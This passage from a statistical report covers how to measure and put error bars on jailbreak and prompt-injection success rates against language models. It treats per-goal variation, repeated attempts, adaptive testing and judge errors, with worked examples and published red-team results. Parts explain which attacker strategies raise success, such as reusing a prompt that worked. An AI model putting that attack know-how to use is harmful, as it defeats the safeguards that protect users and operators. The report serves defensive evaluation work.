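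Jones and colleagues also count the prompts whose success probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the 50-prompt example, one prompt, or 2% of the list, exceeds a threshold of 50%. This percentage equals the average only by coincidence. The count helps identify prompts that an attacker could rely on, but it leaves out a prompt that works 49% of the time.

Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst few per cent of cases, which makes it a compromise between the average and the maximum. Risk managers in finance, who also call it conditional value at risk, use it to describe the size of rare losses. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how bad the worst cases are. The worst 5% of 50 prompts is two and a half prompts, so we take the most successful prompt, one of the two weaker ones and half of the other: (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.025) / 2.5, or 39%. If the most successful prompt worked only 10% of the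 time, the expected shortfall would fall to 7%, but the 95th percentile would still be 5%.

The choice of percentage is arbitrary and makes a large difference. The mean success rate is 90% for the worst 2% and 20% for the worst 10%. A tester should choose the percentage before seeing the results and say whether the list consists of prompts or goals.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied the measure to 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged how harmful each answer was. The paper argues that averages conceal large differences in the worst cases. Its main results support this only weakly, because the average and the mean of the worst 5% rank the models in the same order, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, change places. Abhishek and colleagues could not reliably separate some neighbouring models,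 and they recommend sorting models into tiers.

In *SHARP*, when the harm score could not exceed 1, the mean of the worst 5% was above 0.96 for ten of the 11 models and hardly distinguished them. Attack success probabilities have the same ceiling, so expected shortfall will often be close to 100% for weak models. *SHARP*'s formula averages all results at or above a given percentile, which works when the scores are all different but can fail on attack results because many of them are zero. In the 50-prompt example, the 90th percentile is zero, so the formula averages every prompt and gives 2%, when the mean of the worst 10% is 20%. Sorting the results and averaging the top few per cent avoids this error.

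A tester can also report what share of the successes came from the top prompts. In the example, the best prompt accounts for 90% of the successes expected from one pass through the list (0.90 of 1.00). This figure is useful to whoever has to fix the model. Blocking that prompt would cut the average from 2% to 0.2%. An attacker who tried each of the other 49 prompts once would still have an almost 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and may also find a new wording for the blocked prompt.

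The share doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because it would still be 90% if every prompt worked a thousand times less often. It is also unreliable when successes are few. If only one attempt in the whole test succeeds, one prompt accounts for 100% of the successes. Unequal effort, which Dziemian and colleagues saw in their contest, also distorts the share, so a fair calculation gives every prompt the same number of attempts.

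### Attempts and money until the first success

Another summary of the same data is the number of attempts an attacker needs. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An attacker who draws a random prompt from the 50 for each attempt needs 50 attempts on average, and half of such attackers succeed by the 35th. An attacker who knows the best prompt needs 1.1 on average. Operators can compare these figures directly with a rate limit or with the number of failed attempts their monitoring allows.

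The average number of attempts needed to break a goal is useless when attackers never break some goals, because those goals would take infinitely many attempts, or at least more than the test allowed. Leaving them out makes the model look weaker than it is. If attackers break 40 of 100 goals and need a median of 20 attempts for those 40, the median for all 100 exceeds the attempt budget, and the tester doesn't know by how much.

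*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Its automated attacker had up to ten strategies for each of 176 harmful requests, with a conversation of up to ten turns per strategy. The paper's "discovery curve" plots the share of requests for which at least one of the first s strategies worked. This is the ASR@k curve with each whole strategy counted as one attempt, and requests for which all ten strategies failed remain in the denominator.

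Talokar and colleagues then add up the ten heights of the curve. Suppose two models both end with 60% of requests broken. If all the successes on one model come with the first strategy, its total is 6.0, and if all those on the other come with the tenth, its total is 0.6. The total can therefore distinguish models that have the same final success rate. But it combines how early requests are broken with how many are broken, so different patterns can give the same total. A model on which the first strategy breaks 20% of requests and later ones break no more has a total of 2.0, and so does a model that resists the first eight strategies completely and then fails on every request at the ninth.

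Their attacker stops at the first success. This saves money, but the tester learns only when the attacker first achieved a goal, not how reliably the attacker can achieve it. Stopping early also rules out Chen and colleagues' estimator, which assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance.

Measuring an attacker's effort in money or computing time instead of attempts allows fairer comparisons between attacks whose attempts differ in cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average spending per goal by the success rate to get a cost per successful jailbreak. It then divides the cost with a defence by the cost without it, so a defence that doubles the attacker's cost scores 2. When no attack succeeds, the cost per success is undefined and a tester can give only a lower bound, as Timm and colleagues did for the models that no jailbreak broke.

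The average number of attempts per success has the same weaknesses as other averages. Models A and B from the first part of the report have an attempt-level success rate of 1%, so each requires 100 attempts per success on average. An attacker can achieve any goal on A in about that many attempts. On B, the weak 5% of goals take an average of five attempts each, and attacks on the other goals never succeed.

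### Success on every repeat

Some attackers need an attack that works every time they use it, perhaps because they get only one live chance after a long rehearsal or need several steps to succeed in a row. The relevant figure for them is the probability that all k attempts succeed, p^k, averaged over prompts or goals.

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, which calls it pass^k. The paper contrasts it with pass@k, which suits finding a solution, whereas a customer needs the agent to get it right each time. The unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 90 successes in 100 attempts and k = 10, this gives 33%. The shortcut 0.9^10 gives 35%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that it overestimates on average because it can count the same success more than once.

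Monteuuis and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks and argue that a prompt that works repeatedly is more dangerous than one that succeeded by chance. In the 50-prompt example, the best prompt has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and the average chance over all prompts is 0.7%. But a low figure does not prove safety. If every prompt worked half the time, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only 0.1%, even though an attacker would succeed on about half of all attempts.

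Two models with the same average success rate can differ in how often they succeed on every repeat. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tasks rather than attacks, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single runs. GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on a share that rounds to zero. GLM-5.2 almost always got one group of tasks right, whereas Kimi K3's successes were spread over tasks that it got right only some of the time.

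### Why variation among goals and among prompts have opposite effects

The same two models show how unevenness affects success within k attempts. For two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds plus the chance that both succeed always equals twice the average success rate. GLM-5.2 passed both of two runs on 21% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 17%. The chance of at least one pass in two runs was therefore about 37% for GLM-5.2 and 41% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3, the less consistent model, gained more from a second run.

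The same holds for attacks on goals, which is why the formula for ASR@2 subtracts the variance. With the mean fixed, a higher variance lowers the probability of at least one success and raises the probability of two by the same amount. More successes fall on goals that an earlier attempt already achieved, and these repeat successes don't raise ASR@k.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the counterpart for success on all k attempts. If a hidden condition affects every attempt, and m is the average success probability of one attempt, the chance that all k succeed is at least m^k. The paper suggests treating an observed figure much higher than m^k as a warning against modeling the attempts as independent draws with a single success probability.

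With prompts, the effect of variation depends on what the attacker does. Consider attackers with 50 attempts each at the goal in the example:

- An attacker who picks one prompt at random and keeps using it succeeds 5.7% of the time.
- An attacker who draws a prompt at random for every attempt succeeds 64% of the time.
- An attacker who tries each prompt once succeeds 91% of the time.
- An attacker who already knows the best prompt succeeds 90% of the time on the first try and 99% within two.

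Suppose instead that all 50 prompts worked 2% of the time. The average would be the same, but the first three attackers would each succeed 64% of the time, and no prompt would be better than the others. Unevenness therefore hurts an attacker who is stuck with one random prompt. It makes no difference to one who picks a new prompt at random for each attempt, because only the average matters. It helps one who works through the list, because for a given average, the chance that every prompt fails is highest when all prompts are equally effective.

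This explains why goals and prompts behave differently. An attacker who wants a particular file can change prompts freely but cannot swap that goal for an easier one, so they are stuck with its difficulty as if the goal had been drawn at random. For an attacker who would accept any harmful result, goals are as interchangeable as prompts.

Attackers don't need to know the best prompt in advance, because a success is strong evidence that they have found it. If someone draws a prompt at random and it works, the chance that it will work again is the average of p² divided by the average of p. In the example, that is 1.63% divided by 2%, or 81.5%, up from 2% on the first attempt.

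There is some evidence that people reuse successful attacks. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) found that targets of prompt-injection attacks later used the same texts in 1.45% of cases, about 45 times as often as they used comparable texts in circulation. When the attack had succeeded against them, the rate was 10.0%, and most of that reuse happened within a day. A prompt can also work for more than one goal. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of an earlier public contest, found that most successful attacks were tailored to one behaviour and one model, but a significant minority worked on several behaviours and several models with minimal changes.

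When attackers share prompts, ASR@k for random draws describes only the first attacker to find a prompt that works. In the example, that attacker needs about 50 attempts, and everyone who later receives the prompt needs about one. In this case, the maximum and the top prompt's share of successes are more informative to a defender than the average.

### Matching the statistic to the question

Testers can calculate nearly all of these statistics from one file if they run a fixed number of attempts on every pair of goal and prompt and record the number of attempts and successes for each pair. The table gives the values for the 50-prompt example.

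| Question | Statistic | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How many successes will a large number of random attempts produce? | Attempt-level rate | 2%, or 20 per 1,000 attempts |
| Will an attacker who draws prompts at random succeed within k attempts? | ASR@k, as a curve | 18% for k = 10, 64% for k = 50 |
| Will an attacker who tries every prompt once succeed? | Chance of at least one success in one pass through the list | 91% |
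| How well does a typical prompt work? | Median | 0% |
| What success probability do only the top few per cent of prompts exceed? | Upper quantile, here the 95th percentile | 5% |
| How well do the most dangerous prompts work on average? | Expected shortfall, here for the worst 5% | 39% |
| What can an attacker do who knows the best prompt? | Maximum, measured on fresh attempts | 90% |
| How much would blocking one prompt help? | Share of successes from the top prompt | 90% |
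| How long does an attacker have to keep trying? | Median attempts (or cost) until the first success, with the share of goals never broken | 35 attempts with random draws |
| Will an attack work every time? | Success on all k repeats, here for k = 10 | 35% for the best prompt, 0.7% on average |

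## Dividing the test budget and putting error bars on the result

The 50-prompt example assumed that the tester knew every success probability exactly. A real tester must estimate them from a limited number of attempts, and would get a different result if they repeated the test with new goals. The size of that difference depends heavily on how the tester divides the attempts among goals, and sometimes barely depends on the total number of attempts.

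*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a method for calculating this uncertainty in tests of language models. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. In an attack test, goals take the place of questions.

### More goals or more attempts per goal

Suppose a tester draws G goals from such a population and makes n attempts on each. The success probability p varies among goals, with mean m and variance v. The observed success rate on one goal can differ from m for two reasons. The goal may be easier or harder than average, which contributes the variance v. Luck in the n attempts also moves the observed rate away from that goal's own p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. This luck averages out to zero whichever goal the tester draws, so the two variances add. Averaging over G independent goals divides the total by G:

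variance of the mean = v/G + (average of p(1 − p))/(Gn).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical result lies from the true average.

More attempts per goal shrink only the second term. Suppose p has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 4%, as it would if one goal in 17 had p = 17% and attacks on the others never worked. Then v is 0.0016, and the average of p(1 − p) is m − m² − v, or 0.0083. If the tester makes 8,000 attempts on 40 goals, the first term is 0.00004 and the second is about 0.000001, so almost all the uncertainty comes from which 40 goals the tester drew. The standard error is 0.64 percentage points, which is large for an average of 1%, and unlimited attempts on the same 40 goals would lower it only to 0.63. There is also a 9% chance that the 40 goals include none of the goals with p = 17%, in which case all 8,000 attempts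 fail.

Spreading the same 8,000 attempts over 400 goals cuts the standard error to 0.22 points:

| Goals | Attempts per goal | Standard error of the average | Largest k for which the test can directly show ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0.64 points | 200 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.46 points | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.22 points | 20 |
| 800 | 10 | 0.17 points | 10 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.11 points | 1 |

As the last column shows, 20 attempts per goal cannot directly measure success within 200, because Chen and colleagues' estimator needs at least k attempts on each goal. If p = 0.5% for a goal, all 20 attempts fail 90% of the time, and the goal then looks the same as one that nobody can break. Yet an attacker with 200 attempts would achieve it 63% of the time. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) recommends the direct estimator whenever the test has enough attempts, and a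 fitted statistical model only for larger k.

A tester who needs both figures can split the same budget of 8,000 attempts, giving 200 to each of 20 randomly chosen goals and 20 to each of 200 others. The standard error of the average is then 0.30 points, and the estimate of success within 200 attempts comes from 20 goals. The tester has to choose those 20 before seeing any results.

The table also ignores the cost of writing goals. An agent scenario may need its own simulated inbox, files and success check, whereas another attempt on it costs only computing time. If a new goal costs as much as a attempts, the standard error for a given budget is smallest when

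n = √(a × (average of p(1 − p)) / v).

In the example, this gives about 23 attempts per goal if a goal uses as much of the budget as 100 attempts, and about 72 if it uses as much as 1,000. The tester can roughly estimate v from a pilot test with at least two attempts per goal, because a single attempt per goal can't separate differences between goals from luck.

The benefit of repeating attempts at each goal shrinks quickly. In the example, going from one attempt per goal to 20 removes 80% of the variance, and going from 20 to 200 removes only another 4% of the original amount. Feng and colleagues also simulated tests with 159 goals to estimate how p varies, and found that 50 attempts per goal gave nearly the same precision as 1,000.

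Setting the model's temperature to zero also seems to save attempts, since each prompt then gives the same result every time and needs only one. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to know about the model at that temperature. It changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn random variation within questions into variation between them, which repetition cannot reduce. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it triples the variance between questions. In an attack test at temperature zero, a prompt that normally works 17% of the time would probably look harmless.

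### Early stopping, unequal attempts and adaptive allocation

The variance formula assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance, but many attack tools stop working on a goal after the first success. Suppose such a tool gets up to 200 attempts on each of 17 goals, one with p = 17% and 16 that it cannot break. The true average is 1%. The tool needs about six attempts to break the weak goal and makes 3,200 on the others, so dividing total successes by total attempts gives about 0.03%. Calculating a rate for each goal and then averaging the rates gives an expected result of 2.1%, which is too high because a success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100%.

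Stopping early doesn't affect the share of goals broken within k attempts, for any k up to the limit, because later attempts on a broken goal can't change that share. A tester who also wants to estimate p can let the tool continue until the second success. An unbiased estimate is then 1/(n − 1), where n is the total number of attempts. If the tool reaches the limit before a second success, the tester divides successes by attempts.

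Unequal numbers of attempts cause fewer problems if the tester chose them without looking at the results. Averaging the goals' success rates still gives an unbiased estimate, although goals with few attempts make it noisier. The share of goals with at least one success is harder to interpret, because more attempts at a goal make a success more likely. A tester can correct for this by calculating ASR@k with Chen and colleagues' estimator, with k no larger than the smallest number of attempts on any goal.

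The worst distortions occur when testers use early results to decide which prompts to try more. Suppose a tester tries each prompt in the 50-prompt example ten times, then gives 90 more attempts to every prompt that succeeded at least once. The prompt that works 90% of the time will almost certainly get the extra attempts, while the 47 prompts that never work will not. Dividing all successes by all attempts would then give about 14%, although the average success probability across the 50 prompts is 2%.

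Estimates for single prompts err in the opposite direction. Under the same rule, a prompt with p = 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten initial attempts and keeping an estimate of zero. If at least one attempt succeeds, the 90 extra attempts shrink the upward bias from selecting on that success. Across both outcomes, the prompt's estimated rate averages 6.9%, below its true rate of 10%. The tester can avoid both errors by using only the first ten attempts on each prompt for the average, and only the later attempts to measure the prompts that went through.

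Adaptive allocation can still be worthwhile, but where the extra attempts should go depends on the question. A tester looking for the most dangerous prompt should concentrate on the promising ones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict success within many attempts, so it concentrates on the problems that look hardest. Whether the success rate per attempt, p, is 25% or 75% makes almost no difference to success within 200 attempts, but the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a lot. For one simple estimator, the paper shows that the number of attempts on a problem should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where k is the number of attempts in the prediction. This is highest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.25% when k is 200.

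This strategy clearly beat equal allocation in simulations with many easy problems and a few hard ones, but Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate its benefit on their real data. The strategy requires a statistical model that can handle unequal numbers of attempts. It also assumes that p stays fixed, so it does not apply to attackers that learn from their failures.

With a small budget, an adaptive rule may not try some prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested such a rule on JailbreakBench. The rule had not tried every prompt until it had spent an average of four attempts per prompt. Before that, the estimates for untried prompts came entirely from the testers' starting assumptions.

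### Retesting the prompts that look best

Luck inflates the highest observed success rate among many prompts, so the tester should measure that prompt again on fresh attempts. The bias can be large even when every prompt gets the same number of attempts. If 50 prompts each have a true success rate of 2% and get ten attempts, there is a 56% chance that at least one prompt succeeds two or more times, giving it an observed rate of at least 20%. The highest observed rate averages about 16%, eight times the true rate.

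In this example, 100 new attempts on the apparent winner would produce about two successes. Retesting several prompts makes sense because a good one may have done poorly by chance. A prompt with p = 20% fails ten times in a row 11% of the time, and the tester would then drop it.

Retesting five prompts and reporting only the best brings back some of the bias. If all five have p = 2% and get 100 fresh attempts each, the highest observed rate will average about 3.7%. The tester should either report all five or use one batch of attempts to choose the best prompt and another to measure it.

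Selection can also make comparisons between models unfair. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan contest. The benchmark's makers chose attacks that worked on many models, so the success rate describes those attacks and not typical ones. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. Attacks that succeeded against Gemini partly by luck, or because participants had fitted them to it, were more likely to be selected.

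### Error bars when one goal holds every success

In the computer-use test of Opus 5, Anthropic counted 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of 14 scenarios. The usual standard error of a proportion is √(r(1 − r)/N) for an observed success rate r over N attempts, which gives 0.14 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it would run from 0.27% to 0.81%.

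This calculation treats all 2,800 attempts as independent evidence. But attempts on the same scenario share its difficulty, and the 200th failure on a scenario adds little information about any other scenario. A clustered standard error therefore treats the scenario as the independent unit. When every scenario has the same number of attempts, the tester can calculate the success rate in each one, take the standard deviation of the 14 rates and divide it by the square root of 14. For one rate of 7.5% and 13 zeros, the result is 0.54 points, as large as the estimate itself. (Miller's formula gives 0.52, because it omits a small correction for the number of clusters.)

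When all the successes come from a single goal, the standard error equals the estimate, no matter how many goals there are. These 2,800 attempts estimate the average over similar scenarios about as precisely as 186 independent attempts would.

Differences of this size also occur in ordinary tests. Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The simple formula gave 0.44. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

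The smaller figure is nearly right if the question is only how the model performs on these 14 scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If someone repeated the Opus 5 test on the same 14 scenarios, the differences between scenarios would add no uncertainty, and the standard error would be 0.13 points, provided that attempts within a scenario are independent. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

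An operator usually cares about scenarios not on the list, so the clustered error is the relevant one. It still assumes that the 14 scenarios resemble a random sample of what the operator will face. If the tester picked unusually hard or easy scenarios, the error bars don't reflect that.

Even the clustered standard error gives a poor interval here. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.54% produces a range from −0.5% to 1.6%, which includes impossible negative success rates. The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Fourteen scenarios with one success among them are too little data for that approximation.

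Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated how often such intervals contain the true value. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it much less often. The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which suits the method better than most attack tests do. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 independent attempts will have no successes at all, and the interval will shrink to a single point at zero.

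Counting broken scenarios avoids assuming a bell curve. The attacker broke one of 14 scenarios within 200 attempts, which gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval of about 0.2% to 34% for the underlying share. If the true share were at the lower end, the chance of one or more broken scenarios would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of one or none would be 2.5%. On this evidence, the attacker might be able to break as few as one in 500 similar scenarios or as many as one in three.

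Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well with small samples. Here it runs from 1.3% to 31%, which hardly changes the conclusion. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the 14 scenarios.

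### Why the bootstrap fails here

Many testers calculate intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing new data sets from the observed one to see how much the result varies. For clustered data, they should draw whole goals with all their attempts. For the Opus 5 test, a program would draw 14 scenarios at random from the 14, with repetition allowed, calculate their average success rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

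The broken scenario would be missing from 35% of these samples, making their average zero. It would appear once in 38%, for an average of 0.54%, and twice in 19%, for an average of 1.07%. The interval would run from 0% to 1.6%. Because the program can only draw from scenarios the tester tried, no sample can contain a scenario where half of all attempts succeed, or two different weak scenarios, however common these may be outside the test.

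The bootstrap fails completely if none of the tested goals is weak. Suppose one goal in 17 has p = 17%, as before, and a tester tries 14 goals. There is a 43% chance that none of the 14 is weak. In that case, every bootstrap sample averages zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A 95% interval will therefore contain the true average at most 57% of the time.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in large tests with simple averages, where the standard formulas are enough. In Arawjo's simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. When Arawjo compared two systems on the same pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items.

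### Modelling the differences between goals

Alternatively, a hierarchical model can describe the variation in p explicitly. It assumes that the goals' success probabilities come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the goals together, and derives the uncertainty from it. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. Simple and clustered standard errors both gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

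Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a related method that is well established in other fields. They fitted these mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that the method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but required extra assumptions.

They also separate inconsistent answers to the same question from differences between questions. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two kinds of problem, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic problems, their answers to any given table question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. The same analysis would distinguish model A from model B in the first part of the report.

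The assumptions matter more with attack data. If all the successes come from one of 14 scenarios, the data provide very little information about how many other weak scenarios exist, so the answer depends largely on the type of distribution the tester chose. A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a starting assumption about which success rates are plausible. Bowyer and colleagues treated all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which tends to overstate the success rate of an attacker who seldom succeeds. They found that their intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones even when the prior was wrong. A tester can check how much the prior affects the result for a particular data set by repeating the analysis with a different one.

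A statistical model cannot make up for goals that were never tested. Tironi and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to 20 language models' results on 30 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each problem. The intervals for success over 60 attempts contained the reference value for every language model, but they were 25 to 30 points wide because 30 problems are too few to represent all similar problems.

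### What zero successes can rule out

When no attack succeeds, the standard formulas give an error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A simple upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^N, the chance that N independent attempts all fail, drops to 5%. This is approximately 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is a one-sided 95% limit, and the upper end of a two-sided exact 95% interval is about 3.7/N.

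Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, with extended thinking and its strongest safeguards. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. Applying the rule to the 1,290 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Applying it to the 129 scenarios gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that this attacker could break within ten attempts.

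The upper limit of 0.23% is valid only if all attempts are independent. Suppose that attacks succeed on every attempt in 2% of similar scenarios and never succeed in the rest. The attempt-level rate would be 2%, but a sample of 129 scenarios would have a 7% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. A tester who wants to make no assumptions about how scenarios differ should therefore also use 2.3% as the upper limit for the attempt-level rate. Testing 1,290 different scenarios with one attempt each would have justified the 0.23% limit.

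The evidence about any single scenario is weaker still. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success probability as high as 26%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts. More generally, if the success probability is at the upper limit from n failures, the next n attempts are 95% likely to include a success. So 200 failures don't rule out that another 200 attempts on the same scenario would probably break it.

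All these limits apply only to the attacker, safeguards and type of scenario in the test. The rule of three doesn't cover a more skilful attacker or a kind of goal that the tester never considered. It also assumes that the judge recognises every success. If the judge misses half of them, the limit for the attempt-level rate under the independence assumption doubles to 0.46%.

### Comparing two models on the same goals

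The difference between two models' success rates can be much more certain than either rate. If both models face the same goals, a sample with too many easy goals raises both rates, and much of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. For attack tests, this means subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each goal, taking the standard deviation of the G differences and dividing by √G.

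Pairing the models on the same goals helps more when the goals where attacks often succeed against one model are also the ones where they often succeed against the other. Suppose each model has the same mean and spread of p as in the first example, and each gets 200 attempts on 40 goals. With separate goals for each model, the standard error of the difference is 0.91 points. With shared goals and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' success probabilities, it falls to 0.43. Pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that a negative correlation would increase the variance.

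Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions that a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of goals is about

7.85 × (variance of the difference in p + average of p(1 − p)/n for each model) / δ².

With the same assumptions, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 460 goals, with 20 attempts per goal on each model. With 200 attempts per goal, about 230 goals would be enough, but the test would need five times as many attempts in total. The 14 scenarios in the computer-use test are far too few to detect a difference this small.

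With extended thinking off, adding a safeguard that checks what the agent reads appeared to raise the attack success rate in Anthropic's results from 0.39% to 0.43%. That is 12 successes instead of 11, and Anthropic says the difference is indistinguishable from noise. The difference between 15 successes with thinking and 11 without, both with no added safeguard, could also be noise. If all of these successes came from the same scenario, its success rate was 7.5% with thinking and 5.5% without, and the 2-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points.

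To compare two models by the share of goals broken at least once, the tester needs only the goals that attacks broke on one model but not the other. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks broke 13 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and seven of the same 40 on Claude Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking. If all seven were among the 13, the models differ on six scenarios, all broken only on Opus 5. A split this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time if the models were equally robust. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the models differ on 20 scenarios, and equally robust models would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to seven 26% of the time. The published totals fit both cases, so a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is.

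This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Arawjo recommends the slightly less strict mid-p version, and Bonett and Price's interval for the size of the difference. In Arawjo's simulations, that interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues proposed for paired data.

Comparing many models creates another selection problem. The 13 models in the Gray Swan contest form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally robust, about four of those pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. Arawjo advises correcting for the number of comparisons, but warns that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, is too strict when all the comparisons use the same items. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the shared items.

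Readers can't do these calculations from a percentage alone. For clustered errors, they need the number of successes and attempts for each goal, and for paired comparisons, they need those counts for both models, with matching goal names. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* asks researchers to publish records of individual attempts. With a suitable file, software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons, can do the arithmetic.

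## How errors in judging grow with the number of attempts

The error bars in the previous part account for luck and the choice of goals, but almost all of them assume that the judge got every verdict right. Judges make mistakes, and if one success in k attempts is enough to count a goal as broken, the judge has k chances to make a mistake on that goal.

### Why false alarms accumulate

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. Suppose this rate is 1%, and a tester makes 100 attempts at each of many goals that nobody can break. If the judge's errors are independent, they accumulate just as real successes with a 1% chance per attempt would. The judge then marks about 63% of the goals as broken (1 − 0.99^100), even though the measured success rate per attempt is only one percentage point too high.

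Missed successes push the result down. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a judge with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f marks it as a success with probability

sp + f(1 − p).

Replacing p in 1 − (1 − p)^k with the probability that the judge reports a success on a single attempt gives the chance that it marks the goal as broken within k attempts. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms but misses half of all successes. For a goal with p = 0.5%, it reports a success within 100 attempts 22% of the time, although the attacker actually succeeds 39% of the time. For a goal with p = 5%, it reports 92% instead of 99%, because the attacker usually succeeds more than once and the judge needs to detect only one success.

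A judge's false positives and false negatives can cancel in the average and still distort ASR@k. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the rest, so the true average is 2%. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured average is 1.98%. But after 100 attempts per goal, the judge will have marked 67% of the goals as broken, when only 10% are.

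These figures assume independent errors, but a judge that mistakes one refusal for a success may well make the same mistake on the next refusal for the same goal. Suppose the 1% false-positive rate comes entirely from 5% of the goals, where the judge is wrong about a fifth of the failures. After 100 attempts per goal, it will wrongly mark about 5% of the goals as successes, compared with 63% if the errors were independent. These are the same numbers as for models A and B in the first part.

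False alarms inflate ASR@k less when they are clustered on a few goals than when they are scattered, but they are easier to mistake for a real weakness, which also shows up as many successes on a few goals. Clustered misses lower ASR@k more than scattered ones, because if the judge never recognises success on a particular goal, more attempts won't reveal it.

### Measured error rates

Real judges often have false-positive rates above 1%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models attacked with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. One of the researchers labelled every answer and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, and its last column applies the formula for independent errors to their false-positive rates.

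| Judge | False alarms (992 failures) | Misses (48 successes) | Measured success rate | Unbroken goals marked as broken after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 27 (2.7%) | 7 (15%) | 6.5% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 (2.0%) | 3 (6%) | 6.3% | 87% |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 (0.6%) | 21 (44%) | 3.2% | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 (4.5%) | 35 (73%) | 5.6% | 99% |

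On single answers, all four judges come within two percentage points of the human figure. OpenAI Moderation misses nearly three quarters of the successes, but its false alarms roughly offset these misses.

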